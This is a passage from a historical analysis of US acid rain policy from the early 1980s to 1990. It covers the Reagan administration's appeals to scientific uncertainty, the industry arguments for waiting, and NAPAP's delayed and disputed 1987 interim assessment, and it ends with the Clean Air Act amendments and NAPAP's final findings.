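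This is the clearest case of research being used to delay regulation in these years. Ruckelshaus had proposed an emissions cut months earlier, and Stockman had attacked the proposal because of its cost. When senators were considering control bills, the administration justified inaction on scientific grounds rather than cost. Ruckelshaus may have thought the evidence justified a small program but not the eight or ten million tons of cuts in the bills. As head of an agency, he also had to defend the president's policy, whatever he had recommended in private. Neither point explains why the administration considered the science too weak for any new controls.

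That winter Reagan's proposed budget for fiscal 1985 doubled the money planned for federal acid rain research, from $27.6 million to $55.5 million. *More of the same on acid rain*, a 1984 article in BioScience, summed up the proposal as a doubling of research funds "but no controls". The money was for an extensive survey of lakes, a study of effects on forests, research on how pollutants travel, and more monitoring of wet and dry deposition.

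Several of these projects would fill gaps that scientists had identified by 1981, so the research was worth doing. But Reagan proposed it after both his EPA administrator and his science office's panel had recommended cutting emissions. The $55.5 million was NAPAP's budget, so he was offering the program itself as his acid rain policy, which went further than general appeals to uncertainty.

### The case for waiting

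In November 1983 the utilities' institute made the most careful argument for doing research first. It accepted that power plants contributed to acid rain and that some Adirondack lakes were too acidic for sport fish, but it questioned what a large cut in emissions would achieve.

The institute mainly argued that controls could target the wrong plants. Scientists could not yet tell whether local or distant plants contributed most to the acid in a particular lake, so Congress might spend billions of dollars a year on emission cuts that did little for the lakes it wanted to save. Acid rain was also not the only cause of acid lakes, since sediment samples showed that some had been acidic for hundreds or thousands of years.

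Another argument for waiting was that the institute was helping to develop two cleaner ways of generating power from coal. A demonstration plant for one, fluidized-bed combustion, was due to start in 1989. A 100-megawatt plant using the other, which turned coal into gas before burning it, was due to start in California in 1984. Richard Balzhiser, a senior vice president, expected utilities to be able to buy such plants by the mid-to-late 1990s. He argued that they would do more for the environment in the long run than "costly retrofitting of middle-aged boilers". Utilities that spent heavily on scrubbers for old plants would have a reason to keep those plants running.

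Meanwhile, owners and officials could add lime to acidified lakes, as Sweden was doing, at a small fraction of the cost of controlling emissions. The institute also said that if lakes and forests were suffering measurable and irreversible damage every year, that would "clearly justify greater urgency" than slow damage that could be undone.

To find out, the institute proposed a five-year, $890 million national program that would expand the federal research plan. EPRI Journal lists three questions the program could answer by 1988: which resources were at risk, where countermeasures would protect them best, and which controls were most cost-effective. Nearly 60 percent of the budget was for emission controls and for treating lakes and watersheds, so this was partly a plan to make action cheaper. But $555 million had no source of funding yet.

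The institute had also sponsored a computer model, called ADEPT, for weighing whether to delay controls. An analyst draws a tree whose branches are choices, such as whether to impose controls now, and uncertain outcomes, such as how much lakes would improve. The analyst assigns each outcome a probability and a cost in dollars, and the model calculates the expected cost of each choice. In principle, it could estimate whether the results of more research would be worth the damage done in the meantime. The journal describes a narrower use, in which a group of utilities in Minnesota and Wisconsin examined stricter controls in Minnesota and found that the extra benefits would be very small compared with the extra cost.

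The coal industry was more dismissive of the evidence. Richard Kerch managed air quality for Consolidation Coal, which opposed new controls. In *Acid Deposition* (1984), a talk to a West Virginia mining symposium that March, he argued that existing law gave enough protection while research continued. He cited the long record at Hubbard Brook, which showed no significant trend in the acidity of rain between 1963 and 1978. He also cited a researcher who had found 188 American lakes with at least nine years of measurements, of which 18 had become more acidic, 71 had become less acidic and 99 had not changed significantly. Kerch thought that scientists had understated the role of sources in the Northeast itself. He warned that if he was right and Congress cut midwestern emissions, people would believe they had solved the problem and put off an effective remedy.

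Rain that stays equally acidic for fifteen years can keep using up the buffer in a lake and its soil, so Kerch's figures did not show that the lakes were safe. Kerch himself put the pH of rain in the Northeast at 4.0 to 4.6, compared with about 5 for unpolluted rain, so the Northeast's rain contained two and a half to ten times as much acid.

A greater weakness in the case for waiting was that its supporters could not say when the wait would end. Balzhiser promised answers to key questions by 1988. But another article in the same issue said that conclusive trends in deposition and damage would take "another 5 years, 10 years, or even more" of field observation. Kerch thought any damage was so slow that scientists probably could not detect significant changes for a decade or two. On that view, Congress could wait five years and still not know whether the lakes were getting worse. A count of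 acidic lakes, however, required only a good survey and would have told Congress much of what it needed to know about the size of the problem.

Some of those who cited scientific uncertainty also had commercial concerns. The National Coal Association officially opposed any new law, but its members disagreed about which kind would be worst. According to Oran, producers of high-sulfur coal hinted privately that they would prefer a law requiring scrubbers if they had to accept cuts. Producers of low-sulfur coal, who stood to gain if utilities switched fuels, had formed a separate lobby. These positions were based on the coal market, and better data on lakes would not have changed them.

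### Acting now or waiting for the research

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency that served Congress, had advised the committees on acid rain since 1980. It published its study of the choice in June 1984, a month after the House subcommittee's vote. Its advisory panel included Kerch and an official of the Electric Power Research Institute, as well as Likens and a representative of the Natural Resources Defense Council.

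The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)'s *Acid Rain and Transported Air Pollutants* (1984) supported part of each side's case. OTA estimated that about 3,000 lakes and 23,000 miles of streams in the eastern United States were already acidic or extremely vulnerable. Cutting emissions by eight to ten million tons a year would probably protect all but the most sensitive waters in many of the areas that received the most acid, and would cost about $3 billion to $6 billion a year. Cutting ten million tons from existing sources would raise electricity rates by 2 to 3 percent on average, but if utilities also had to offset future growth in emissions, the increase could reach 10 to 15 percent in several states. If utilities could choose how to comply, regions with high-sulfur coal would have 20,000 to 30,000 fewer mining jobs than expected, and low-sulfur regions would gain about as many. High-sulfur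 coal producers had claimed a loss of more than 40,000 jobs.

OTA also estimated that once Congress passed a law, utilities would need at least six or seven years, and possibly more than ten, to plan and build for large emission cuts. If Congress waited another four to six years for the federal research, lower deposition would be 10 to 16 years away, or more. Counting from 1984, the cuts would come between about 1994 and 2000 instead of in the early 1990s.

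OTA estimated that, without new controls, cleaner facilities would take 30 to 45 years to replace most existing sources. This weakened the argument for waiting for new coal technology, because even a very clean new plant does not reduce the emissions of an old one that stays open.

According to OTA's analysis, a control program would involve no major expenditure for at least five years after Congress passed it. Congress could change the requirements at a relatively modest cost until two or three years before the deadline, when heavy construction had to begin. It could therefore pass a law in 1984, let the research continue, and adjust the required cuts before utilities had spent most of the money. Such a law would have provided much of what opponents hoped to gain by waiting.

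This argument had limits. Even a law that is easy to amend on paper may be hard to get Congress to change, because members would have to negotiate the regional bargain again. OTA also could not predict how much damage would occur during a delay, or how much more efficient a program designed at the end of the decade would be, so it did not say which risk was greater. But it judged that even substantial further research was unlikely to give Congress significant guidance in the near term, and that no amount would resolve disagreements over values. In December 1984 GAO also described the decision as a choice between risking environmental damage that the country might have avoided and risking the economic effects of controls that might prove unwarranted.

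### The envoys' report

Canada kept the issue on Reagan's agenda. In March 1985 he and Prime Minister Brian Mulroney each appointed an envoy to look for a joint solution. Reagan chose Drew Lewis, his former transportation secretary, and Mulroney chose William Davis, a former premier of Ontario.

Lewis soon broke with the administration's position. In September 1985 he told a meeting of New England governors that he would recommend that the administration admit there was a problem. He compared denying that sulfur caused acid rain to denying that smoking caused cancer. Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Emissary on Acid Rain Calls for Action* describes him as the first top federal official to accept that acid rain required immediate action and not just more study. Governor Madeleine Kunin of Vermont said that governors usually spent much of such meetings trying to convince the speaker that a problem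 existed.

In December 1985, by contrast, EPA's Lee Thomas told a Senate hearing that the administration might not decide how to deal with acid rain for another three years. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported that this was a year longer than his previous estimate. A decision on that schedule would have come in December 1988, Reagan's last full month in office. Whatever Thomas intended, that would have left most of the work of passing and enforcing a control law to the next president.

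Lewis and Davis presented their report on 8 January 1986. "We can't keep studying this thing to death," Lewis said afterwards, according to Time's *Calling for a $5 Billion Remedy*. The envoys proposed that the United States spend $5 billion over five years on ways to burn coal more cleanly, with the government and industry each paying half. James Miller, who had succeeded Stockman as budget director, asked where the money would come from.

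Despite Lewis's impatience, the report did not call for a specific cut in emissions. *Acid rain: diversion or action?* (1986), a Christian Science Monitor editorial published the following week, noted that it was the only one of three major studies under Reagan not to recommend one. The editorial argued that utilities could halve emissions with existing technology, adding between 60 cents and $4.50 a month to a household's electricity bill. It welcomed the report as an admission that the problem was real, but feared that the program could become a diversion. The envoys had in effect adopted the utilities' case for cleaner coal technology without setting a deadline for using it.

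Reagan endorsed the report "fully" on 19 March 1986. *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Canada-United States Report* (Speakes, 1986) called acid rain a serious environmental problem and said more needed to be done. The administration set aside $700 million for clean-coal research through fiscal 1991 and promised an $800 million demonstration program with industry, though it admitted that it did not yet have all the funds the envoys had recommended. It told agencies to "identify and assess" ways of reducing emissions but proposed no required cuts.

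The administration no longer argued, as it had when Ruckelshaus testified in 1984, that the science was too weak to justify action. It now wanted to wait mainly for cheaper technology. Research on acid rain itself continued to grow. Speakes said the government had spent $255 million on it since 1982, had requested $85 million for fiscal 1987 and planned to spend $225 million more by 1989.

Mitchell tried again in 1987. The Senate environment committee approved his clean air bill, which included controls on acid rain, but Congress adjourned in 1988 before the full Senate voted on it.

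## Late assessments and the disputed summary of 1987

Some members of Congress wanted to wait for the science, and NAPAP told them in its annual reports for 1983 and 1984 to expect assessments in 1985, 1987 and 1989. The program's scientists would continue to publish separate studies, and the assessments would combine the results to help policymakers decide how best to control acid rain. GAO reviewed the program in 1986 at the request of Representative John Dingell, who chaired a House oversight subcommittee, and found that NAPAP had released no assessments as of February 1987.

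The program had planned its assessments in stages. In 1985 it would summarize the science, estimate current damage and explain how uncertain its findings were. The 1987 and 1989 assessments would be integrated, which meant tracing how a change in emissions would affect lakes, forests and buildings, then comparing the value of those effects with the cost of the controls. Congress could have used an integrated assessment to learn, for example, the benefits of a 10 percent cut in sulfur dioxide.

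### The draft of 1985

A task group of mainly EPA and Energy Department officials began work on the first assessment in fiscal 1983. By the end of fiscal 1985 it had spent about $6.7 million on assessments, mostly on this one. By late 1985 the group had finished everything except the executive summary, and the agencies had reviewed the text.

NAPAP's executive director, a NOAA official, resigned that spring. He had coordinated the agencies by consensus and had little power to give orders. The agencies' leaders, who met as NAPAP's Joint Chairs Council under the EPA administrator, decided they needed one person who could direct the research and be accountable for it. In September they hired Laurence Kulp, a geochemist who had taught at Columbia University and run research at the timber company Weyerhaeuser.

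In November Kulp decided to rework the draft substantially because he thought it had too many data gaps and relied on too many assumptions. The official who had coordinated the draft told GAO that NAPAP could have released it by December 1985. Among the agencies' representatives on the program's scientific committee, one thought the draft too poor to publish, while others would have released it after a good edit. Two believed that meeting the deadline would have made NAPAP more credible. Kulp said that dissatisfaction with the draft was widespread at every agency except EPA.

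The revision took far longer than Kulp expected, and NAPAP kept announcing new dates.

| When NAPAP gave the date | Promised release |
|---|---|
| December 1985 | Spring 1986 |
| April 1986 | October 1986 |
| July 1986 | End of 1986 |
| October 1986 | Early 1987 |
| December 1986 | June 1987 |

The assessment finally came out on 17 September 1987. Kulp had renamed it the "first interim assessment" and rescheduled the next two for spring 1988 and fall 1990. According to Pielke and Betsill, the 1988 assessment never appeared.

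### Why the revision took so long

The reorganization caused part of the delay. In October 1985 the council disbanded the task group that had written the draft and gave its work to Kulp. Over the next year the agencies moved some of the group's staff to other jobs, and others helped only part-time. In fiscal 1986 just two people in Kulp's office worked on the assessment, and both had other duties. Kulp had expected to hire six or seven scientists quickly, but the council took about six months to approve two.

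Kulp also had less authority than his title suggested. Each agency paid for its own projects, so he could request studies but not order them. The scientists who led the task groups answered to a supervisor in their own agency as well as to Kulp, and some put NAPAP second. The Interior Department changed the leader of the group studying damage to buildings and metals three times in a year. Kulp could appeal to the council, but he did not want to do so regularly. He told GAO that the program might have worked better if Congress had given the money and the responsibility to one agency.

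Every document also had to satisfy many readers. Fifty-nine officials from twelve agencies, along with four presidential appointees, reviewed the annual report for fiscal 1985. EPA and the Energy Department often disagreed about how much anyone could conclude from the research. Kulp risked a serious conflict if he published something an agency rejected, and a "lowest common denominator" with few conclusions if he published only what all of them accepted. Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues (2019) describe a similar pressure in *Discerning Experts*, a study of scientific assessments that includes NAPAP. Scientists who write assessments often feel they must speak with one voice because they fear that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance.

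Kulp's own habits slowed the work. He checked every detail of the chapters and also reviewed the descriptions of about 175 research projects for a separate planning document. He spent 153 days of fiscal 1986 traveling, mostly to learn about the research and to represent the program. He worked with each chapter's author separately, and one told GAO that he did not know what the others were writing. The scientists responsible for lakes and streams gave Kulp a draft in January 1986 and met with him only once that year to discuss it. By November they worried that their material was going out of date, and updating chapters that had waited for his review could add to the delay.

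But NAPAP had been missing deadlines long before Kulp arrived. Only the first of the annual reports due each January came out on time, in 1982. The next two were about five months late, and the fourth was ten months late, partly because the executive director and other staff had resigned. The report for fiscal 1985, the first that Kulp oversaw from the start, was thirteen months late.

### The loss of policy analysis

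NAPAP began to retreat from policy questions before it hired Kulp. The task group in charge of the assessments was originally called Assessments and Policy Analysis. It dropped "Policy Analysis" from its name in 1984, after the agencies decided to leave that work to their own policy offices. Outside experts who reviewed the group's work that February admired its quality but thought NAPAP was too cautious about drawing the evidence together for policymakers.

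Under Kulp the program stopped funding the models it had begun building for integrated assessments. EPA's representative told GAO that the modeling had proved too uncertain. By early 1987 the agencies' representatives could not agree on whether even the final assessment would be integrated. An integrated assessment would need a reliable model of how pollutants travel, which was already a year behind schedule, and equations for how much damage a given amount of acid does.

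Economic research nearly disappeared. It had cost only about $300,000 a year, and nobody replaced the two economists who led it when their appointments lapsed. Kulp said he would not fund more until scientists could quantify the effects of acid rain. Officials who supported him feared that the public would ignore the caveats on any rough estimate and take the numbers out of context.

The 1985 draft estimated that acid rain did between $0.7 billion and $6.7 billion of damage a year to buildings and other materials, with a best guess of $2.25 billion. It put the loss to recreational fishing in the Adirondacks at between $0.7 million and $12 million a year. It suggested that crops might gain slightly from the added nitrogen. For forests, it could only calculate what various hypothetical declines in growth would cost.

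Kulp had good grounds for leaving out the estimate for materials. Reviewers organized by Oak Ridge National Laboratory had concluded that any results based on its equations would be generally suspect, especially for paint, stone and mortar. But the omission had political consequences. OTA had estimated that a large emissions cut would cost $3 billion to $6 billion a year, and an official damage figure of around $2 billion to compare with that, however rough, would have helped supporters of controls answer Stockman's complaint about cost. The estimate for fishing would have helped Stockman instead, although it left out the value that people might place on living lakes where they never fish.

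Kulp was more willing to publish the costs of controls than the costs of damage. GAO expected the interim assessment to contain more information on the cost of reducing emissions than on the cost of the damage. The only estimate of economic damage that Kulp planned to include was for the effect of ozone on crops. Readers would therefore have had figures for the cost of controls and almost none for the cost of damage, which favored waiting even if he did not intend it to.

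Economists who had worked on the draft objected that they could improve their methods while the scientists improved theirs. They wanted to find out, for instance, how often people repaint surfaces that acid rain has damaged. That question did not depend on the chemistry, and the answer would be ready when the chemists had reliable equations. GAO agreed that both kinds of work could proceed at once. It recommended that the council identify the economic information it needed and make sure someone produced it, since the Act required an economic assessment.

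In 1989 EPA set up an Oversight Review Board to evaluate NAPAP. In its 1991 report, as quoted by Pielke and Betsill, the board concluded that assessment had received "tardy and inadequate attention" and "certainly less than ten percent" of the program's money. GAO's figures suggest that the share was usually well below ten percent in the early years. The $6.7 million spent on assessment by 1985 was about 5 percent of NAPAP's funding to that point. The assessment budget was 4.6 percent of the total in fiscal 1986 and about 2.7 percent in fiscal 1987, when NAPAP was trying to finish its first assessment.

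The board thought that scientific and technical interests had set the program's priorities, even though its purpose was to help make policy. It said NAPAP had neglected questions such as how the timing of controls would affect the economy and the environment. Congress had been arguing about that question since 1981, and NAPAP, which opponents of controls cited as a reason to wait, could have studied the effects of delay.

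### Research on the air before research on lakes and forests

Janetos thinks the program also took up its questions in the wrong order. Its designers followed the acid from the smokestack through the air to the ground, and only then to the lakes and trees. Janetos considers this a natural way to explain acid rain but a poor way to organize research. That order made sense only if scientists still doubted that acid rain harmed ecosystems, and they had largely settled that question for lakes by the mid-1980s. Policymakers were asking how much damage there was and whether it would get worse.

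Ecological field studies also take longer than atmospheric ones, so their late start was hard to make up for. Janetos would have funded both kinds at once, even if that left less money for atmospheric research. He credits the atmospheric research with making it possible to propose specific targets and estimate the cost of meeting them, but writes that most of its technical detail never entered the policy discussion in any significant way.

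Janetos writes that the bulk of the money had gone to atmospheric research by the time people began asking about forests. The budget figures only partly support him. GAO reported in December 1985 that research on waters, forests, soils and crops had received about 41 percent of the $133 million provided since 1982. The rest also paid for work on emissions, materials and assessments, so atmospheric research cannot have had a large majority. By fiscal 1986 the share for waters and land had risen to about half.

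His criticism is stronger for forests. Most of NAPAP's research on land before 1984 concerned crops, and the forest program began only in 1985, which left it little time before the final assessment. The leader of the group studying land told GAO that by 1990 the group would have results only from short experiments on seedlings, and that applying them to real forests might be "tenuous at best". The Forest Service thought it might need to monitor trees for 20 to 30 years to get reliable trends.

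### What the summary concluded

The interim assessment filled four volumes, according to the journal abstract of *Executive summary of NAPAP's interim assessment of acidic deposition effects*. Nearly all of the controversy was about the executive summary, in which NAPAP concluded that acid rain had little or no effect on crops and forests, though ground-level ozone might be a serious problem. NAPAP also found that few lakes had become acidic and that further significant acidification was unlikely in the Northeast. *Federal report on acid rain draws criticism*, a news report in *Science*, said the overall impression was "that there is not much to worry about".

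The finding on crops had good support, but only for major annual crops. NAPAP had tested crops such as corn, wheat and soybeans and found no significant loss of yield. It had also planned to study fruit trees and grapes, which matter to some local economies, but moved the money to forest research.

The evidence on forests was much thinner because the main research program was only two years old. The emphasis on ozone came from Kulp, who suspected that ozone, rather than acid, was damaging trees at high elevations and had pushed NAPAP to study it more. Representatives of EPA and the Forest Service, which already had ozone programs, questioned whether this was NAPAP's job and did not want it to take money from research on sulfur and nitrogen. Kulp's suspicion was reasonable, since scientists had long known that ozone damages crops, but the seedling experiments meant to test it were still under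 way in 1987.

The forecast for lakes was also more confident than the state of the research warranted. Early in 1987, GAO reported that NAPAP's lake scientists still planned to investigate how many more lakes would become acidic if deposition stayed at current levels. The program's goals for 1990 included predicting how fast lakes and streams would change. Kulp's summary of September 1987 already gave reassuring answers to both questions for the Northeast. Early model results may have supported those answers, but the program had not yet done the tests it had planned.

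### How a threshold changes the count

The number of lakes counted as acidic depended on the cutoff used. In his 1990 essay, Kulp counts a lake as acid when its pH is below 5, where its acid-neutralizing capacity is roughly zero. His figures come from NAPAP's national survey and exclude very large lakes.

| Region | Share of lake area below pH 5 | Share of lake area below pH 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Adirondacks | 2% | 10% |
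| Northeast | 1% | 6% |
| Upper Midwest | 0% | 2% |
| Southern Blue Ridge | 0% | 0% |
| Mountainous West | 0% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from pH 5 to pH 6 makes the affected area five times as large in the Adirondacks and six times as large in the Northeast. Kulp chose pH 5 because a lake below that level has used up its buffer. He also pointed out that many lakes in sensitive regions had a pH below 6 before industry existed, so counting all lakes below pH 6 would include some that acid rain had not harmed.

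But fish are harmed before a lake loses all its capacity to neutralize acid. Kulp reported that most kinds of sport fish tolerate water above pH 5.5 and that few can maintain a population below 5. He also wrote that the 10 percent of Adirondack lake area below pH 6 "corresponds fairly well" to the share with substandard fish populations. By his own evidence, the higher threshold was the better guide to damage in the Adirondacks, the region that worried people most.

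Counting by area also made the problem look smaller than counting by lake would have. Kulp noted that large lakes with large watersheds do not become significantly acidic, so acidic lakes tended to be small. Suppose a district has nine acidic lakes of 10 acres each and one healthy lake of 910 acres. Ninety percent of its lakes are acidic, but they make up only 9 percent of its lake area. An angler might reasonably care about area, and an ecologist about the number of separate habitats.

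The choice of baseline also affects how polluted the rain appears. Kulp used pH 5.0, which he gave as the natural average over temperate forests, instead of the conventional 5.6. Rain in western Pennsylvania, at pH 4.2, is about 25 times as acidic as the conventional baseline (10^1.4 ≈ 25) but only about six times as acidic as Kulp's (10^0.8 ≈ 6), although Kulp gave the latter figure as about eight.

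A threshold also leaves out lakes that are approaching it. In *Effects of Acid Rain on Freshwater Ecosystems*, a 1988 article in *Science*, Schindler reported substantial declines in the acid-neutralizing capacity of lakes and streams in sensitive parts of northeastern North America. He also found that vulnerable areas were more numerous and widespread than scientists had believed seven years earlier. Schindler and Kulp could both be right about their own measures, because a lake can lose much of its acid-neutralizing capacity while its pH stays well above 5.

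They disagreed about what would happen next. Kulp argued that most lakes in glaciated country flush several times a year, so they come into balance with the rain that feeds them. Because emissions in the Northeast had stayed in roughly the same range for fifty years, he concluded that the lakes had already adjusted and would change little over the next fifty if deposition stayed the same. His argument was weakest on soil. Janetos recalls that in the mid-1980s scientists understood soil chemistry less well than lake chemistry and still disagreed about whether continued acid rain would have delayed effects.

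### The critics and Kulp's reply

Environmental groups attacked the summary before NAPAP released it. The Natural Resources Defense Council called it "political propaganda", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Federal Report on Acid Rain Hotly Disputed*. The groups accused NAPAP of distorting the research, but they did not criticize the three large volumes that reviewed it. Kulp replied, "Frankly I resent it personally, as a professional and as a scientist." He denied that the program was hiding anything and cited the report's statement that some lakes and streams in sensitive regions appeared to have become acidic.

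Kulp's answer was accurate, but it did not address the main complaint. Pielke and Betsill, citing coverage from 1987, write that people widely judged the scientific content "first rate" and objected to what the executive summary emphasized and left out. A summary can mention every important fact and still mislead if it puts the reassuring ones first. Some critics went further and alleged that NAPAP had been biased in choosing which studies to rely on, according to NCASI's *Interim Assessment of the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program*, a bulletin for the forest products industry. The bulletin reprinted the executive summary and the whole forest chapter so that companies could read both.

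The chapters and the summary had also gone through different kinds of review. NAPAP planned to have outside experts check each chapter, and five of them reviewed the one on crops. Janetos writes that Kulp then put his "personal political conclusions" on the results without peer review, and damaged the program's credibility "nearly beyond repair". Janetos worked for EPA, the one agency that had been content with the draft Kulp rejected, so he may have been inclined to judge Kulp harshly. But Kulp's essay shows that he had firm opinions about policy. He called the control bills before Congress in 1990 a "crash effort" that would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposed a strategy he thought would be cheaper and less disruptive.

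The Canadian government objected. Its environment minister, Tom McMillan, said the conclusions were out of step with current research and with public demand for action, according to *NAPAP releases interim assessment*, an article in the *Journal of Forestry*. In February 1988 an air pollution journal published *Canada critiques NAPAP interim assessment report*, a point-by-point rebuttal that drew on relevant information the Americans had omitted. American scientists made similar criticisms, which Canada's obvious interest in American controls does not explain.

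In *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border*, Schindler (1992), a freshwater ecologist at the University of Alberta, gave a more balanced view of the whole program. He described "widespread political interference" and a confusion of science with policy, but he thought NAPAP had produced a number of sound publications and singled out its surveys of water chemistry and its research on the history of lakes. He found it seriously weak on trends over time and on the response of organisms other than fish. NAPAP's own lake scientists had similarly told GAO in 1987 that they had given up on documenting past biological changes because nobody knew what had lived in the lakes before acid rain.

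An independent review might have caught the problems with the summary. In agreements of 1984 and 1985, the council had provided for a committee of outside scientists to advise on the whole program, and NAPAP had set aside $100,000 for it. The National Academy of Sciences was the likely host. An Academy official told GAO that the talks failed mainly because Kulp wanted to control who sat on the committee and what it examined. NAPAP officials said instead that the Academy was slow and expensive, and one argued that it could not be neutral because some of its members had already taken positions on controls.

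The last objection had some basis, since a committee of the Academy's research council had called in 1981 for tighter limits on emissions. The Academy replied that it asked potential committee members to disclose their public statements so it could balance their views. Seven of the ten outside reviewers whom GAO interviewed thought such a committee would be useful. After GAO raised the matter again in 1987, the council decided against one. According to GAO, its reasons were that the reviews would take too long and that outside experts already checked all of NAPAP's major products. The dispute over the executive summary makes the second reason hard to accept.

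### The hearings of 1987 and 1988

Dingell's subcommittee held a hearing on 2 October 1987, about two weeks after the release. Kulp had already resigned. J. Dexter Peach, a GAO official, gave the main evidence on NAPAP's management. In *Management of the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program and EPA's Proposals* (Peach, 1987), he told the members that the controversy strengthened the case for outside review. He doubted that the final assessment would be both on time and substantial, because the program had three years left, no permanent director and too few staff. The agencies still disagreed about policy, and the next director would have no more control over budgets than Kulp had.

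The council had promised some improvements by then. EPA's administrator told GAO he had asked for an interagency group of economists to start work that fall, and for a plan for the 1990 assessment so that the council could staff it properly. Peach wanted the council's members to step in themselves when their agencies disagreed with the director. He also repeated GAO's earlier warning that Congress would have to decide under uncertainty, whatever NAPAP produced.

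A subcommittee of the House science committee took up the same concerns on 27 April 1988, hearing from NAPAP, four federal agencies and environmental groups. By then the government had spent over a third of a billion dollars on the program. The hearing covered the interim assessment's findings, the plans for the final assessment and whether NAPAP was fulfilling its mission, according to the summary of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National acid precipitation assessment program* (1988).

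Kulp's successor, James Mahoney, set out to repair the program's reputation. Janetos credits him with making the work more open and having the scientific assessments properly reviewed and revised. Janetos thinks Mahoney could do this because the central office was by then strong and visible enough to keep the agencies consistent. Many of the agencies had preferred a weak central office, which left them more influence over the program.

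### Politics and mismanagement

Some critics told GAO that NAPAP was limiting what it gave policymakers to prevent controls. Politics could explain why Kulp held back the draft in 1985. It estimated damage in the billions, and the only agency that liked it was the one that would enforce any controls. But the reviewers' objections to that estimate were serious, and at least one member of the scientific committee also thought the draft was not good enough to publish. GAO found no evidence that anyone in the administration had told Kulp to withhold it.

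Too few staff, too many reviewers and a director who checked everything himself are enough to account for most of the time lost after that. The annual reports were late for similar reasons, and they contained little that anyone would have wanted to suppress. Politics is a poor explanation for the delay, because Kulp's version supported the administration's position and the White House had good reason to want it out in 1986, when Congress was considering new control bills. The chairman of the Joint Chairs Council, a Reagan appointee, had stressed in April 1985 how important it was to finish that year, and in December 1986 he wrote to Kulp to complain about the delays and demand a detailed schedule.

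The absence of policy advice was more clearly political. In April 1986 EPA's administrator, Lee Thomas, wrote to the chairman of the Senate environment committee about why NAPAP's annual reports had never included recommendations. He said the administration did not believe anyone could reasonably decide on more controls "given the uncertainties in the science". This was less than a month after Reagan endorsed the envoys' report, so the administration had not entirely stopped arguing that the science was too weak.

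The administration also kept pushing back the date when the science would be strong enough. In October 1981 an EPA official told a House subcommittee that the first policy recommendations would be ready in two to three years. Four months later she told senators that the main uncertainties would shrink in three to five years. In December 1985 the council's chairman said that recommendations could begin in another two to four years. Better management might have given Congress an assessment in 1985, with rough estimates of the damage for both sides to debate, but it would not have produced a recommendation, because the agencies had already taken policy analysis out of the work and the administration did not think it was time to decide.

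## The final report and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990

James Mahoney became NAPAP's director in 1988 and had until September 1990 to finish the integrated assessment, which was to answer five questions. The first covered damage to waters, land, materials and visibility, and the economic value of that damage. The second covered the link between emissions and deposition, and the third how sensitive the affected resources were to change. The fourth and fifth compared possible futures, including different control programs, so they were the closest to what Congress had to decide.

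Congress started work on the amendments before NAPAP had answered any of the questions put to it. In June 1989 President George H. W. Bush, who had promised in his campaign to be the "environmental president", proposed a revision of the whole Clean Air Act. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* lists acid rain, urban smog and toxic emissions as the three main targets.

### What Congress had at each vote

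| Date | The clean air bill | What NAPAP had released |
|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | Bush proposes his bill | One assessment, the interim one of 1987 |
| 11 October 1989 | A House subcommittee approves it, 21 to 0 | The same |
| 16 November 1989 | The Senate environment committee approves its own version, 15 to 1 | The same |
| 3 April 1990 | The Senate passes its bill, 89 to 11 | Technical reports, which came out during 1990 |
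| 23 May 1990 | The House passes its bill, 401 to 21 | Technical reports |
| July to September 1990 | A conference committee works on the differences | Findings on 27 July; draft answers to question 3 in August and to questions 4 and 5 in September |
| October 1990 | Negotiators agree on acid rain | Drafts of the integrated assessment |
| 15 November 1990 | Bush signs the law | Drafts of the integrated assessment |
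| 1991 | | The final integrated assessment |

On 14 November 1989, according to an EPA chronology, a Senate subcommittee voted for an acid rain title based on Bush's original proposal. The only NAPAP assessment its members could consult was the one from 1987. Schindler writes that a NAPAP representative had officially retracted its summary at a congressional hearing shortly after Kulp resigned. Members also had the program's separate studies, such as the national lake survey, as well as OTA's 1984 comparison of acting and waiting.

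Some reassuring news about acid rain was circulating by the time of the floor votes. On 27 March 1990, a week before the Senate voted, someone entered an article called "Worst Fears on Acid Rain Unrealized" into the Congressional Record, according to GovInfo's index, *Clean Air Restoration and Standards Attainment Act*. But the Senate and Bush disagreed mainly about cost. In January he had threatened to veto the committee's bill because it was too expensive, and in March Senate leaders negotiated a compromise with his administration. Oil & Gas Journal's *Senate Passes Clean Air Act Amendments* (1990) reports the administration's estimate that the compromise would cost the country $20 billion a year on top of the $33 billion it was already spending. The bill also dealt with smog, toxic chemicals and the ozone layer, so the vote of 89 to 11 does not measure support for the acid rain title alone.

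The conference was NAPAP's best chance to influence the law. Each bill was about 700 pages long, and congressional leaders named 147 members to reconcile them (Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Industry Refighting Battles on Clean Air Act*). While they worked, NAPAP released its findings and then its draft comparison of control programs. The negotiators settled the acid rain controls on a Sunday in October, as they resolved the last major differences (Los Angeles Times' *Negotiators Reach Accord on Acid Rain*). They therefore had a few weeks at most to read the draft comparison, which NAPAP might still revise. Both chambers had already voted for the main parts of Bush's plan, so the conference had little reason to reconsider whether to control acid rain at all.

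Mahoney nearly met his deadline, since the last drafts came out in September 1990 as planned. NAPAP's *1990 integrated assessment report* (1991) was published the following year, but even if the final version had been on time, it would have come four months after the House vote. In 1989, Congress lacked one of the earlier assessments that the program had promised and then released late or dropped.

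### What the research found

The final report ran to more than 6,000 pages and contradicted the 1987 interim summary on lakes. NAPAP concluded that acid rain had acidified many lakes and streams in the eastern United States and that many populations of trout and smaller fish had disappeared from the Adirondacks and elsewhere in the Northeast. It also accepted that lakes begin to lose species when their pH falls below 6.0, whereas the interim summary had used a cutoff of 5.0.

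About 4 percent of the lakes in NAPAP's survey were acidic, as Reason reported in 1990, and pollution caused most of the acidification. Schindler writes that acid rain caused the acidity in 75 percent of the acidic streams and 47 percent of the acidic lakes in the East, but he appears to have switched the two figures. The paper he cites, an analysis of the survey by Baker and colleagues, gives the higher figure for lakes. Mine drainage was a major source of acid in streams, which would explain why acid rain accounted for a smaller share of the acidic streams.

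The 4 percent figure leaves out some of the damage. The survey excluded lakes smaller than four hectares (about ten acres), which are the most likely to be acidic. It also counted lakes by their present state, not by how much they had changed. Schindler's team in Ontario had deliberately acidified a lake from pH 6.5 to 5.05, and it lost 30 to 35 percent of its species. The 1987 standard would have classed that lake as undamaged because its pH was still above 5, and it would have classed a bog lake with a natural pH just under 5 as damaged.

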